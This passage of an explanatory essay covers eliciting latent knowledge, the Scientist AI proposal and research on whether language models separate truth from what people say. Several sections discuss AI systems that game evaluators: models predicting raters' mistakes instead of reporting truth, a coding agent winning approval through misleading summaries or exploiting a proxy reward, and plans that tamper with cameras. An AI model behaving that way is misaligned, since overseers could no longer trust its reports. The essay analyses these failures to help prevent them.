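Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that this problem is general. They split a person into a reward function, which is what the person wants, and a *planner*, which turns wants into behaviour and contains all the person's biases. For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner connects the two. At least three absurd explanations therefore fit everything a person does:

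- The person wants nothing in particular and just behaves this way.
- The person is perfectly rational and wants to do exactly what they do.
- The person is perfectly irrational and wants the opposite of everything they do.

Watching the person for longer doesn't help, because the proof already assumes that the observer knows how the person would act in every situation. Acting cautiously doesn't protect an agent that tries to serve such a person either, because whatever the agent does, some reward function that fits the person's behaviour makes its loss at least half of the largest loss possible.

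When several explanations fit equally well, scientists normally prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. The three absurd explanations are close to the shortest possible, since each needs little more than a description of the behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann argue, but do not prove, that a sensible explanation is probably much longer, because it has to specify details such as how strongly an irrelevant number sways what someone will pay, and why the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. They do prove that reversing the signs of both the planner and the reward function gives an explanation about as simple as the sensible one, provided that the programming language can express such reversals briefly.

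The result is a weaker objection in practice than in philosophy. People judge each other's wants and mistakes all the time, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share *normative assumptions* that they cannot have learned from observation alone. These are beliefs about what people are likely to want and what counts as reasonable behaviour. An AI system could start from similar assumptions and learn the rest from data. Dawid and Skene's method also relies on assumptions, but a company can test those by running some of the programs, whereas testing a program cannot show whether a rater is right to value long comments.

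### The truth or what a person would say

Supervisors also cannot check an AI system's answers when the system knows things that they cannot find out. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) introduced the problem of training such a system to report what it knows, which they called *eliciting latent knowledge* (ELK). LessWrong's summary, *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, gives the example of a model that predicts what security cameras will show. If people use it to choose plans that lead to good-looking pictures, some of those plans may work by tampering with the cameras. The model may have enough information to predict the tampering even though the pictures do not reveal it.

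The obvious approach, rewarding the model for correct answers to questions that people can answer, would fully reward two different strategies. The model could report the information it has, or it could predict what a person would say after looking at the pictures. These strategies give different answers only when the person would be wrong, which is when people most need the truth.

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, turn this argument into theorems. They call an answer *honest* if the system considers it the most probable one, and call a system that predicts its evaluator's judgement an *evaluation simulator*. In one of their examples, which is close to the coding agent's situation, a system learns from an engineer's labels to judge whether code is correct, and then has to judge code with faults too subtle for the engineer to find.

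Suppose the engineer labels 1,000 programs and makes 20 mistakes, always by overlooking the same kind of fault. An honest system that judges every program correctly agrees with 980 labels, while an evaluation simulator agrees with all 1,000, so training favours the simulator. Friedl and colleagues prove that if a system can learn to predict an evaluator's mistakes, every system that does as well as possible in all situations is an evaluation simulator.

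If the engineer makes no mistakes on the 1,000 programs, both systems agree with every label, so training favours neither. The second theorem states that a training method with no preference between equally capable systems may then produce the simulator, as long as the evaluator would make mistakes somewhere outside the training data. Error-free labels therefore stop training from favouring the simulator, but they don't guarantee an honest system.

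Modelling the engineer's errors does not remove this difficulty either. A system may represent both whether the code is correct and what the engineer would say about it. If the two match on every labelled program, the labels do not determine which one the system should report when someone asks whether new code is correct.

The second theorem rules out certainty but does not estimate how likely a simulator is, so "impossibility" is a strong word for it. Training might still favour honest systems, for example because reporting a fact is simpler than working out what a person would think of it. The theorem also covers only methods that judge a system by its behaviour, not those that look for signs of truth in a model's internal activity. However, the theorems assume that people and the system describe the world in the same terms, which makes the problem easier.

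Friedl and colleagues write that their results also hold for systems that are not agents, such as the Scientist AI. This is a design by Bengio and colleagues for a system that estimates how probable statements are and has no goals of its own. Its designers try to add the missing distinction to the training data by marking statements about the world differently from records of what people said.

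## How would a Scientist AI infer which statements to believe?

Dawid and Skene's method infers the right answers to a list of questions from the replies of a few raters. The Scientist AI is a proposal to infer whether any statement about the world that someone could write down is true, using roughly the same text that developers train language models on today. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, founded the nonprofit LawZero in Montreal to build it.

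We can usually observe that somebody wrote a sentence, but not whether it is true, and the writer may be lying or mistaken. Bengio and colleagues therefore proposed in 2025 to treat the truth of a sentence as an unobserved cause of what people write. Their design had a *world model*, which generates theories that explain the data, and an *inference machine*, which uses those theories to calculate the probability of an answer. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes a later version, in which a *Predictor* estimates the probability of statements and an *Explainer* suggests which hidden statements to take into account.

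### From text to records

Before training, LawZero would convert the raw data into two kinds of records, a step it calls *contextualisation*. A *factual observation* records a direct measurement, the output of a computation, or a proven statement. A *communication act* records that a particular person or organisation said something, along with the source, venue and time.

| Raw material | Record | Kind |
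|---|---|---|
| A program's output | The program printed 42 when run on this input | Factual observation |
| A theorem with a checked proof | The theorem itself | Factual observation |
| A web page claiming that the Earth constantly accelerates upward | The Flat Earth Society's FAQ stated this in 2025 | Communication act |
| "Red is the best color" | Yoshua Bengio said that red is the best color | Communication act |
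| A rater's click on "works" | This rater marked the coding agent's program as working on 3 May | Communication act |

The last row applies the rule to the coding agent from earlier examples. Every record in the table is true, even where its words are false. Bengio's conference talk *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK* uses the older name *truthification* for this reason. Any doubtful claim becomes a communication act, including claims in scientific papers. The system can still come to believe a scientific theory, but it has to infer from measurements and other evidence that the theory is true.

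The boundary between the two kinds is less clear than it seems from the definitions. Bengio and colleagues give "The Earth orbits the Sun" as an example of a verified fact, although it is not a direct measurement, a computation or a proof. On the 80,000 Hours podcast, host Rob Wiblin suggested that an early version could count as facts only statements that 99.9% of people would agree with. Bengio replied that an early version along these lines was the plan. But contextualisation is supposed to stop a claim from counting as a fact merely because many people repeat it.

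If a true statement is mistakenly treated as a communication act, the system can still infer that it is true. Treating a false statement as a factual observation is more serious, because the system then takes the statement as given and no later evidence can lower its probability. Bengio and colleagues expect such errors to be rare and recommend checks on data quality.

### A variable for every sentence

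Each valid statement names a variable that is 1 if the statement is true and 0 if it is false. "It rains in Montreal on January 1st, 2030" is a valid statement, although nobody knows its value yet. "Hello!" is not, but "Yoshua uttered Hello!" is. The Predictor takes a context x and a statement y and returns Q(y | x), its estimate of the Bayesian posterior

P_n(y | x) = P₀(y | x, D_n)

where D_n is the set of n records and P₀ is the starting set of beliefs. These beliefs cover a vast range of *causal models*, which are programs that calculate each variable from its causes and some random noise. Shorter programs get more weight.

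A language model assigns probabilities to words, so its probability for a particular sentence depends on how people tend to phrase things. Assigning probabilities to statements avoids this. Bengio and colleagues pointed out in 2025 that it also lets the system calculate the probability of a chain of arguments. If the first step has a probability of 90%, and the second has a probability of 80% given the first, the probability that both hold is 72%.

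A user can ask a Scientist AI about the world or about what people would say. The statements "The program works" and "Ana would say that the program works" can have different probabilities. Bengio describes asking what people would say as equivalent to asking an ordinary language model. Only a question about the world should reveal what the system has inferred about the program itself.

The sentences also have to give the hidden variables their meaning. Dawid and Skene's hidden variable has no name, so it could end up measuring whether a summary sounds convincing. In the Scientist AI, the sentence "the program works" is supposed to define the variable. Training will cover only a tiny share of possible sentences, but Bengio expects the system to understand new ones, as language models already do.

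### A reliable source or a promoter

Suppose a website writes a claim, X, which had an even chance of being true before anyone wrote about it. The site is equally likely to be a reliable source or a promoter. A reliable source writes X with a probability of 0.9 if X is true and 0.1 if it is false. A promoter writes X with a probability of 0.9 either way. There are four possibilities:

| Source | X | Starting probability | Chance of writing X | Product |
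|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reliable | True | 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.225 |
| Reliable | False | 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.025 |
| Promoter | True | 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.225 |
| Promoter | False | 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.225 |

The products add up to 0.7, and the two rows in which X is true account for 0.45 of this. The probability of X is therefore 0.45 / 0.7, or 64%. The probability that the site is a promoter has also risen to 64%, because promoters write X more often.

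Now suppose a measurement proves that X is false. Only the second and fourth rows remain, so the probability that the site is a promoter is 0.225 / 0.25 = 90%. If the site then makes a similar, unchecked claim about something else, the system raises that claim's probability only from 50% to 52%, because the site's first claim turned out to be false.

The result depends on the starting beliefs. If only 10% of such sites were promoters, the first claim would have reached 83%. The starting figure matters a great deal for a source that nobody has checked, but it has little effect once enough claims from the same site have been checked.

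Repetition is weaker evidence than it seems if the sources are connected. If ten unrelated sites of this kind all wrote X, the probability of X would rise to 99.7%. If the ten belonged to one group whose members are either all reliable or all promoters, it would reach only 67%, and more members would not raise it further. If a measurement then gave a result 99 times as likely when X is false as when it is true, the probability of X would drop to 2%, and the probability that the group consists of promoters would rise to 99%.

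Bengio gave 80,000 Hours a similar account, using the flat Earth as an example. Even if many people say that the Earth is flat, a better explanation for their claim is that they are a group that shares a false belief, since this also fits everything else we know about the planet.

### Forcing the system to consider the truth

In the example, we knew which hidden facts mattered. In general, the system would have to average over every combination of hidden statements, which is impossible. The Explainer therefore proposes a few that seem relevant to the question. The Predictor gives their probabilities, and the system combines them:

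Q(y | x) ≈ Σ Q(z | x) × Q(y | x, z)

where z runs over the possible truth values of the proposed statements. If the Explainer proposes "the site is a promoter", the calculation for X is 0.64 × 0.5 + 0.36 × 0.9, which again gives 64%. In practice, the system would average over a random sample of such possibilities.

Bengio and colleagues compare the Predictor's direct answers to quick intuition and its averaged answers to slow, deliberate reasoning. For a mathematical conjecture, the hidden statements could be the steps of a proof sketch, which may justify more confidence than a direct guess. The system can show these statements to the user, who can see which ones the answer depends on.

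Whenever a record states that A wrote X, the Explainer must include "X is true" among its candidate explanations. It can add others, such as that A is joking or wants to sell something. Without this rule, the system could explain text only by what people like A tend to write, which is close to what a language model does when it imitates them.

The rule also lets the Predictor learn about X when nobody has checked it. If the Predictor gives X a probability of 10%, it should expect the site in the example to write X 54% of the time, and if it gives X 90%, it should expect this 86% of the time. The record of the site writing X is therefore evidence for X, while other people's denials are evidence against it. Training adjusts the probabilities until they are consistent with each other and with the records.

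### Approval as evidence

The same calculation works for a rater if X is the statement that one of the coding agent's programs works. Suppose the rater is equally likely to check programs carefully or to approve almost anything that comes with a confident summary. With the same numbers as before, the rater's approval raises the probability that the program works from 50% to 64%. If the program then fails when a customer runs it, the probability that the rater is careless rises to 90%, and their next approval raises the probability that a program works by only two percentage points.

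A misleading summary should gain the agent little when approval is treated as evidence rather than as the target. If the summary's confident tone already explains the rater's approval, that approval is only weak evidence about the program.

Bengio and colleagues criticise training on human feedback for rewarding answers according to their effect on evaluators, and they want contextualisation to keep the Predictor from giving answers that users want to hear. They do not discuss using ratings as records, but this is a small extension, since a rating fits their definition of a communication act.

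Unlike Dawid and Skene's method, this approach could also correct a bias that all raters share. A Scientist AI would have the code and the results of running it as well as the ratings, so it could infer that raters' approval depends on the summary rather than the program. It would still have to generalise from those results to programs that nobody has run.

However, if a company trained the coding agent to maximise the Predictor's probability that its programs work, even a good estimate would become a new proxy reward, and the agent could learn to exploit the Predictor's errors.

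### The argument for accuracy

Why should the Predictor's probabilities be right? Bengio and colleagues argue in four steps, which they label A1 to A4:

- **A1.** Contextualisation gives the learning problem a well-defined answer, the posterior given a set of true records.
- **A2.** Hidden facts explain what people write better than imitation does, so training favours a system that estimates them.
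- **A3.** With enough computation, the Predictor's probabilities approach the posterior.
- **A4.** Confident answers that the posterior does not support become vanishingly rare.

A Predictor is called *honest* if its answers depend only on its starting beliefs, the type of model and the data, not on the effects those answers would have. An honest Predictor can still be wrong if it has too little data or poor starting beliefs.

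### Contested claims

Philosophers disagree about whether a moral claim such as "torture is wrong" can be true or false, so someone could object that A1 implicitly assumes an answer. Bengio and colleagues reply that everyone can accept the record that a certain person said torture is wrong. They do not promise that the system will discover moral truths, and they limit the accuracy argument to claims that have a definite truth value.

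This is a good answer for the records, but the difficulty arises again with the Explainer, which has to consider whether X is true whenever someone asserts X. A person or program must first decide whether a sentence makes a claim about the world. For example, Bengio and colleagues treat "Red is the best color" as a preference phrased as a fact.

A rater's remark that long comments make a program better is harder to classify. If contextualisation treats it as a preference, the system has no reason to check whether the rater is mistaken. If it treats the remark as a claim, the system may assign a probability to a matter of taste. Armstrong and Mindermann's problem of telling preferences from mistakes now arises during data preparation.

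### Too few facts

Outside mathematics and science, almost all the training records would be communication acts, so the Predictor would rarely see factual observations about history or psychology. People will still want to ask it about both. Bengio and colleagues answer that the rule about "X is true" gives the Predictor practice with factual statements in every domain where people make claims.

For A2, they also need the hidden facts to contribute substantially to explaining the records, and they give several reasons to expect this. People's beliefs usually depend on the state of the world, so facts come before statements in the causal chain. A single fact about a chemical compound can explain what many people wrote about it in different contexts. Facts also constrain each other. Two contradictory claims cannot both be true, even when the records correctly show that people made both.

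These are assumptions, as Bengio and colleagues acknowledge, and developers would have to test them on a real system. The main risk is that a hidden variable called "X is true" comes to stand for something else, such as "most informed people believe X". Such a shared belief would also explain many records at once, and it is a more direct cause of what people write than X is. The rule makes the Predictor give a number for "X is true", but it can't ensure that the number is about X.

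Bengio and colleagues reply that a variable with a shifted meaning would have to fit every paraphrase, translation, contradiction and measurement related to X. They expect it to fail somewhere, or to need a longer description, which would make it less probable under the starting beliefs. This is persuasive for a topic with many measurements. If the records on a topic contain only opinions, the truth and the informed opinion may never differ in the data.

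When an audience member asked which part of the programme might be hardest, Bengio named this drift in meaning and said he could not completely rule it out. The 2026 paper recommends phrasing a question both as a fact and as a report of what someone said, then comparing the system's answers. Researchers can already try this with ordinary language models.

### Inference that nobody can complete

Nobody can calculate the posterior exactly, because that would mean weighing every program that might describe the world. Bengio and colleagues reply that A3 describes what happens in the limit, and that a user can leave a safety margin until then. Suppose a company wants to block any action with a probability of harm above 5%, and the Predictor is off by at most 2 percentage points. The company can do this by allowing only actions to which the Predictor assigns a probability of harm below 3%.

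This also makes it possible to ask definite questions about uncertain events. Even if it's impossible to know in advance whether an action will cause harm, the statement "given these records, the probability of harm is below 5%" is either true or false, and a system with enough computing power could work out which.

The margin is only as good as the estimate of the Predictor's error, and measuring that error directly would require the posterior, which nobody can calculate. Bengio and colleagues leave this problem to future work. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that he has a recipe for training the system to estimate its own uncertainty.

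Averaging over hidden statements is supposed to bring the Predictor closer to the posterior. *Latent Coherence* (Potash, 2026) tested how consistently seven ordinary language models handle such averages without any Scientist AI training. In one type of problem, a model read some sources' track records and their reports about a claim. In separate conversations, it then estimated the probability of the claim, the probability that a source was careful, and the probability of the claim if that source were careful, and if it were careless. Potash used the averaging formula to combine the later estimates and compared the result with the first.

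The two results differed by an average of only 1.5 percentage points for GPT-6.1 Sol and 1.9 for Claude Opus 5.5. Claude Haiku 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4-Pro were clearly inconsistent, even after allowing for changes caused by rewording the questions. Their typical gap was equivalent to 7 to 9 percentage points for a probability near 50%. Longer reasoning was not associated with greater consistency, and the two most consistent models wrote the least.

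In all seven models, the more inconsistent answers also tended to be further from the truth, so a developer could use inconsistency as a warning sign without knowing the right answer. When Gemini's two results clearly disagreed, their average was closer to the truth in 64% of cases. But for Haiku and DeepSeek, the direct answer had the smaller error on average, partly because DeepSeek misjudged the probabilities of the hidden statements. An Explainer can suggest the right hidden statements and still make an answer worse if the Predictor misjudges them.

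These problems involved only a few hidden possibilities, and a model can be consistent and still wrong about everything. Still, the results suggest that the best existing models already have much of the consistency the design needs for simple questions about sources.

### Reliable when confident

A4 uses a precise definition of overconfidence. With the tolerance set at 10%, the Predictor fails on a question if it gives a probability above 95% when the posterior is below 90%, or below 5% when the posterior is above 10%. Bengio and colleagues prove that such failures become rare with enough training. The proof is short because it assumes that the Predictor gets close to the posterior on nearly all the questions it will face. Each failure requires a gap of more than 5 percentage points between the Predictor's probability and the posterior, so failures can occur on only a few questions.

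The hard part is therefore the assumption, not the proof. How rare the exceptions are also depends on who is asking. Bengio and colleagues compare them to the failures of a well-established scientific theory when experiments reach conditions nobody had tested. Ordinary users might rarely encounter an exception, but an agent that searches thousands of questions for an error could find one, just as a search through thousands of programs finds the look-up program.

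This is also the basis of the partial answer to eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting a system to report what it knows when people can't check. Bengio describes the Predictor as a classifier with three outputs: true, false and unknown. It learns from statements whose truth is certain, and with enough data and computation it should generalise to other statements that follow from them. In the worst case, it reports only what people could have worked out themselves and answers "unknown" to everything else. People could then still trust its confident answers, although they would learn little from an "unknown".

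Suppose the coding agent's program has a fault too subtle for an engineer to find. The Predictor's internal activity may contain enough information to detect the fault, while its output gives the program only a 50% chance of working. A company that ships programs only when the Predictor is at least 95% sure they work would reject this one, but it would also reject many good programs. Bengio and colleagues accept that hidden layers may contain deductions that never appear in the output, and that their definition of caution does not rule this out.

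Friedl and colleagues' theorems challenge the more important half of this answer. Error-free labels do not rule out a system that predicts the engineer's judgement, and such a system would be confident about the faulty program.

The Scientist AI's training is meant to go further by also penalising answers to unlabelled questions that are inconsistent with the system's other probabilities. If only the posterior can score perfectly, a system that predicts the engineer's judgement will lose points wherever that judgement differs from the posterior. This again depends on A2, because the penalty only helps if "the program works" means that the program works rather than that an engineer would approve of it.

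The Explainer offers a second, weaker protection. The hidden statements it uses are in ordinary language and contribute to the answer, so people can look for suspicious ones. Bengio and colleagues argue that an explanation that only looks plausible would make the probabilities inconsistent, which training penalises. They concede that this check would miss information the system cannot put into words, and describe the problem as only partly solved.

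### From requirements to a working system

The 2026 paper reports no experiments. For most parts of the design, it states conditions a working version must meet but doesn't explain how to build one.

| Part | What the paper specifies | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Contextualisation | Two kinds of record, details of the source, and communication acts as the default | An algorithm that sorts real text, and how often it would make mistakes |
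| Starting beliefs | Broad and neutral, with some weight on at least one correct causal model | A particular set of starting beliefs |
| Training objective | A perfect score only for the posterior, and no reward for the consequences of answers | A concrete formula, and how close training would get |
| Explainer | "X is true" among the explanations whenever someone asserts X | How to find the other hidden statements that matter |

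Contextualisation is probably the most urgent gap, because everything else depends on the records it produces. A developer could use a language model to sort the text, but that model was trained to imitate people and may share their misconceptions. It would then record as facts the same errors that the Scientist AI is supposed to detect.

LawZero does not plan to wait for all of this. In 2025, Bengio and colleagues planned to fine-tune an existing model in the short term so that it generates explanatory hypotheses and can help block harmful actions by other AI systems. In the long term, they want to train a new system from scratch, and the 2026 paper also rules out starting the full Predictor from an existing language model. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that the early "scrappy" system will not meet all the conditions, so the mathematics probably won't apply to it, but he expects the system to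 be good enough for its first job.

In July 2026, LawZero (2026) announced that the chip company Nvidia had donated computing resources for training and evaluating core components of the Scientist AI. LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, according to *How to keep AI in check?*, a November 2026 article in the Canadian publication Be Giant. If these products start from existing language models, good results would be evidence that contextualised data make a model more honest, but would not test the claim that a system trained from scratch approaches the posterior.

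## Do language models separate what is true from what people say?

The argument for the Scientist AI's accuracy includes the claim that if a statement's truth helps explain what many people write, a system trained to explain their writing should learn to estimate whether the statement is true. Researchers have tested parts of this claim on ordinary language models, which learn from text that presents facts and opinions in the same form.

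### Why predicting text may require truth

A language model represents the text it has read as lists of numbers. In many models, a weighted sum of these numbers separates true statements from false ones, and the same sum works across very different subjects. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) examines why a model would learn this distinction when it is trained only to predict the next word.

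Their explanation is that false statements tend to occur together. A text that calls the moon landing a hoax is more likely than most to also call the Earth flat, so a model that detects that the first claim is false can better predict the second.

They tested this with artificial data. Each example consists of a subject, an attribute, a second subject and a second attribute, such as "capital of France, Paris, nationality of Churchill, British". With probability ρ, both attributes are correct. Otherwise, the generator picks both at random. A model that ignores truth has to give the correct second attribute a probability of about ρ every time. A model that checks the first attribute can give the correct second one a probability of nearly 1 if the first was right and nearly 0 if it was wrong. When there are many possible attributes, checking saves an average of

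H(ρ) = −ρ log₂ ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂ (1 − ρ)

bits per prediction, where saving one bit means typically giving twice the probability to what comes next. The saving is 1 bit if half the examples are true, 0.72 bits if 80% are, and only 0.08 bits if 99% are.

Even 0.08 bits was enough for a small model trained on 99% true examples to learn to represent truth. The model memorised the correct attributes within 1,000 batches. After about 7,500 batches, it abruptly began to represent whether the first attribute was correct, and its predictions on false examples improved at about the same time. This representation never appeared when every example was true.

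Ravfogel and colleagues found related behaviour in Meta's 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. After two false sentences, the model gave the correct last word of a factual sentence less than a quarter of the probability it gave after two true ones. Shifting the model's internal activity in the "true" direction tended to bring the probability back up, which suggests that this representation of truth influences what the model writes.

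Their evidence that falsehoods cluster in real text is weaker. In a set of news articles, two events labelled "certainly false" appeared in the same article about twice as often as expected by chance. But labels of this type record whether a text presents an event as having happened, so the events labelled "certainly false" include ones that the article correctly denies.

Truth and popular opinion also coincide in the artificial data, because the correct attribute is the one that most often follows its subject and the errors are random. If most writers gave the same wrong capital for a country, the same training would lead a model to treat that capital as true.

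### Errors that follow a rule

In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) trained models on mathematics problems that each appeared once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one, so errors were as common as the truth. In one version of the data, the errors were random. In another, the errors for each type of problem all followed a single false rule, which made them as orderly as the truth.

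Researchers usually measure a model's preference for correct answers by comparing the correct answer with one wrong answer, which can be misleading. Suppose half the answers to a problem in the training data are correct and the rest are split evenly among five wrong answers. A model that merely copies these frequencies gives the correct answer a probability of 50% and each wrong one 10%, so the correct answer is more likely than any single wrong one even though the model has no preference for correct answers. Krestnikov therefore compared the correct answer with all the wrong ones together, so that such a model scores exactly 50%.

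On this measure, a model with 86 million parameters scored 59.0% when the errors were random, but only 48.8% when they followed a consistent false rule. The second score is slightly below 50% because the wrong solutions were a little shorter, and shorter text tends to get a higher probability. Models with 0.4 to 3 billion parameters scored 55 to 57% with random errors and 49 to 51% with consistent ones. Training filtered out some of the random errors but almost none of the consistent ones.

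The frequency of the false rule did affect which answer models preferred. They preferred the false answer in 72% of comparisons when the false rule produced 60% of the solutions, and in 90% when it produced 80%. Krestnikov also tested consistent errors in ordinary prose by replacing names in Wikipedia paragraphs the same way throughout, so that every "France" became "Japan". Models trained on a mix of both versions did not favour the originals.

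The paper's title reflects an explanation that Krestnikov no longer considers established. The idea was that training compresses its data, and that truth wins because it takes less space to describe than a collection of errors. Krestnikov has withdrawn three claims from the first version:

- The preference for truth grows with the length of the description that the false system needs.
- Models favour consistent errors over the truth.
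- The preference for truth over random errors appears in models of every size.

The main evidence for the first claim was an experiment in which adding a second false rule raised the score on the older measure from 47% to 79%, but on the stricter measure the score stayed at 48%. The second claim came from the difference in length between right and wrong solutions. The third failed because, on the main data, only the largest of the four models, with 86 million parameters, showed the preference.

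The withdrawal matters for the Scientist AI because the system's starting beliefs favour short programs, and Bengio and colleagues expect facts to be a compact explanation of what people write. Krestnikov's results don't refute that expectation. The models weren't given any information about who wrote each solution or any measurements to check it against, so little in the data counted against the false rule. A variant with extra verification steps raised the score for correct answers on the older measure, but Krestnikov did not test it on the stricter one. The correct answer also slightly beat one consistent error, at 55.6%, and Krestnikov has no explanation for this exception.

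### Looking for truth without labels

A model might represent truth internally and still write falsehoods. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) tried to read the truth directly from a model's internal activity without human labels, an early approach to eliciting latent knowledge.

Their method, *contrast-consistent search* (CCS), turns each question into two statements, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". A small formula called a *probe* converts the model's internal activity on each statement into a probability that it is true, p⁺ for "Yes" and p⁻ for "No". Training adjusts only the probe, to minimise the sum of two terms:

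consistency loss = (p⁺ − (1 − p⁻))²

confidence loss = (the smaller of p⁺ and p⁻)²

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. A probe could make it zero by answering 0.5 to everything, so the second term penalises this. A probe that gives 0.9 and 0.2 has a loss of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, while one that gives 0.5 twice has a loss of 0 + 0.25 = 0.25.

CCS averaged 71.2% accuracy, compared with 67.2% for asking the models directly and 83.7% for a probe trained on correct labels. When Burns and colleagues put wrongly answered questions before the real one, the accuracy of one model's own answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS stayed accurate. But CCS only sorts answers into two groups, without identifying which group is true. The same mirror-image problem arises when estimating raters' accuracy. Burns and colleagues avoided it in their tests by counting whichever choice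 was more accurate.

A more serious problem is that many properties besides truth satisfy both terms. *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma et al., 2023) proves that a probe can achieve a perfect loss by tracking any yes-or-no property of the questions. For example, a probe could set p⁺ = 1 and p⁻ = 0 for every question with an even number of letters, and do the reverse for the rest. Both terms would be zero, though the probe would have learned nothing about the answers.

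The proof shows only that such probes exist, so Farquhar and colleagues also tested which probes training produces. They took film reviews, which a probe normally sorts into positive and negative, and added the word "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt. Many of the trained probes sorted the reviews perfectly by the added word, and accuracy at telling positive reviews from negative ones fell to chance. In another test, the prompt described a character named Alice as an expert whose answers everyone copies, and gave a randomly chosen opinion of each review as hers. The probes learned to predict Alice's opinion. The meaning of the Scientist AI's variables could drift in the same way.

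### Labels that predict each other

*Internal Coherence Maximization* (ICM) asks for more than consistency between a statement and its negation. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, use a language model to find a whole set of labels that predict one another. A set of labels gets the score

U = α × Σ log P(label of example i | example i and all the other labelled examples) − number of contradictions

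where α sets the balance between the two parts. The first part is high if the model could confidently guess each label from the rest. The second penalises contradictions, such as marking two different answers to the same sum as correct. Without it, giving every example the same label could score well.

There are too many possible sets to try them all, so the method searches step by step:

1. Label a few examples, typically eight, at random.
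2. Pick an example and give it the label that the model finds most likely, given the others.
3. Change labels where necessary to remove contradictions.
4. Keep the result if the score rises. If it falls, keep the result only with a certain probability, which shrinks for larger drops and as the search continues.

The researchers then trained the same model on the labels it had produced.

| Task | ICM | Training on supplied labels | CCS |
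|---|---|---|---|
| Judging solutions to school mathematics problems | 77.0% | 78.1% | 67.0% |
| Telling correct answers from common misconceptions | 90.9% | 92.0% | 63.0% |
| Choosing the more helpful and harmless answer | 68.0% | 65.5% | 53.0% |

The supplied labels were correct in the first two tasks and came from individual human raters in the third. The second task uses TruthfulQA, a set of questions that many people answer wrongly because of popular myths. The result on this task is the best evidence here that a model can separate truth from what people say, since the pretrained model, with 70 billion parameters, did so without human labels.

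However, TruthfulQA can't measure how models handle false beliefs that nobody has yet disputed, because somebody has to recognise a belief as false before it can appear in the test. The internet also contains many corrections of well-known myths, and Llama may have seen the test itself during training. Wen and colleagues couldn't rule this out because they had no access to its training data.

Wen and colleagues also built a task that they expected ICM to fail. They defined a poem as better if it mentioned the sun, and asked for the better of two poems. ICM did no better than chance, because the model did not associate quality with the sun. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) shows more generally that ICM and several related methods search for the answers that are jointly most probable under the pretrained model, and that this works if the model approximates the process that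 generated the data well. A misconception in the pretrained model can therefore survive, because answers that fit it will also fit each other.

Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) argue in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* that earlier tests were too easy. They tried a range of methods on harder data. These included CCS and a relative of ICM that uses less compute and produces labels of similar accuracy. No method did reliably well on any of their three challenges.

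In the first challenge, something else in the data stands out more than truth. When the prompt mentioned that a character agreed with one of two mathematical solutions, most methods lost over 10 percentage points of accuracy. Extra punctuation lowered accuracy by less than 5 points for most of them. On political statements from a fact-checking website, nearly all the methods tracked whether a statement leaned left or right more closely than whether it was correct, even when the prompt asked about correctness.

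The second challenge is unbalanced data. A company that wants to detect malicious code will have mostly harmless examples. When 99% or all of the examples were harmless, no method trained on them had more than a 75% chance of ranking a harmless set of commands above a malicious one. A probe trained on a separate set of easy, labelled statements reached 87% with the larger of two models.

The third challenge mixes mathematics with political opinions that are neither true nor false. A good method would be confident about the mathematics and uncertain about the opinions, but every method was about equally confident about both. The Scientist AI would have the same problem whenever contextualisation wrongly labels a preference as a claim about the world.

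Using ensembles of probes, or combining labelled and unlabelled training, helped only in some cases. Canavan and colleagues warn that such failures can go unnoticed, because people would use these methods when they have no correct labels to check the answers against. Their study did not cover methods that retrain the whole model, such as the one Wen and colleagues used.

### Does it matter who said it?

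A system that infers truth from testimony must also give more weight to better sources. Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues (2026), in *Information Discernment in Large Language Models*, tested whether models do this in about 670,000 trials. They asked a model a question with a numerical answer, told it that a news site had given a certain figure, and asked again. The 132 sites varied in popularity and expert-rated reliability, and the figures ranged from a third to three times the true value.

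In comparisons between two sites that gave the same figure for the same question, the models changed their answer more for the more reliable site only 51 to 52% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Popularity influenced the models about twice as much as reliability, though both effects were tiny. The models started with a wrong answer in nearly two-thirds of trials, so they often had something to learn.

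One cause is that the models often misjudged the sites. When they were asked to rate each site's reliability first, their ratings had a correlation of only 0.41 with the expert ratings. They also made limited use of their own ratings, which had a correlation of only 0.46 with how far they changed their answers. Newer and larger models were better at telling accurate claims from inaccurate ones, but no better at weighing sources. The most recent model tested was GPT-5, from 2025, so these results may understate what current models can do.

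*Hearsay or Fact?* (Jhang, 2026) tested more recent models on a distinction close to the one contextualisation makes. A model first estimates the probability of a statement, such as that it has rained because the ground is wet. The prompt then adds new information, such as that a water festival is taking place nearby, and presents it either as something the model has learned or as something that "someone said". The model then estimates the probability again.

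In all 15 set-ups, which included GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, the estimates moved in the expected direction by 16 to 29 percentage points on average. In 13 of them, the report moved the estimate 2 to 9 points less than the plain fact did. Ordinary models therefore already treat the two forms differently, but only slightly. We can't tell whether they discount reports enough, because nobody knows the right discount for an anonymous remark about everyday life. In several set-ups, reports also moved the estimate in the wrong direction more often than plain facts did, which merely trusting reports less would not explain.

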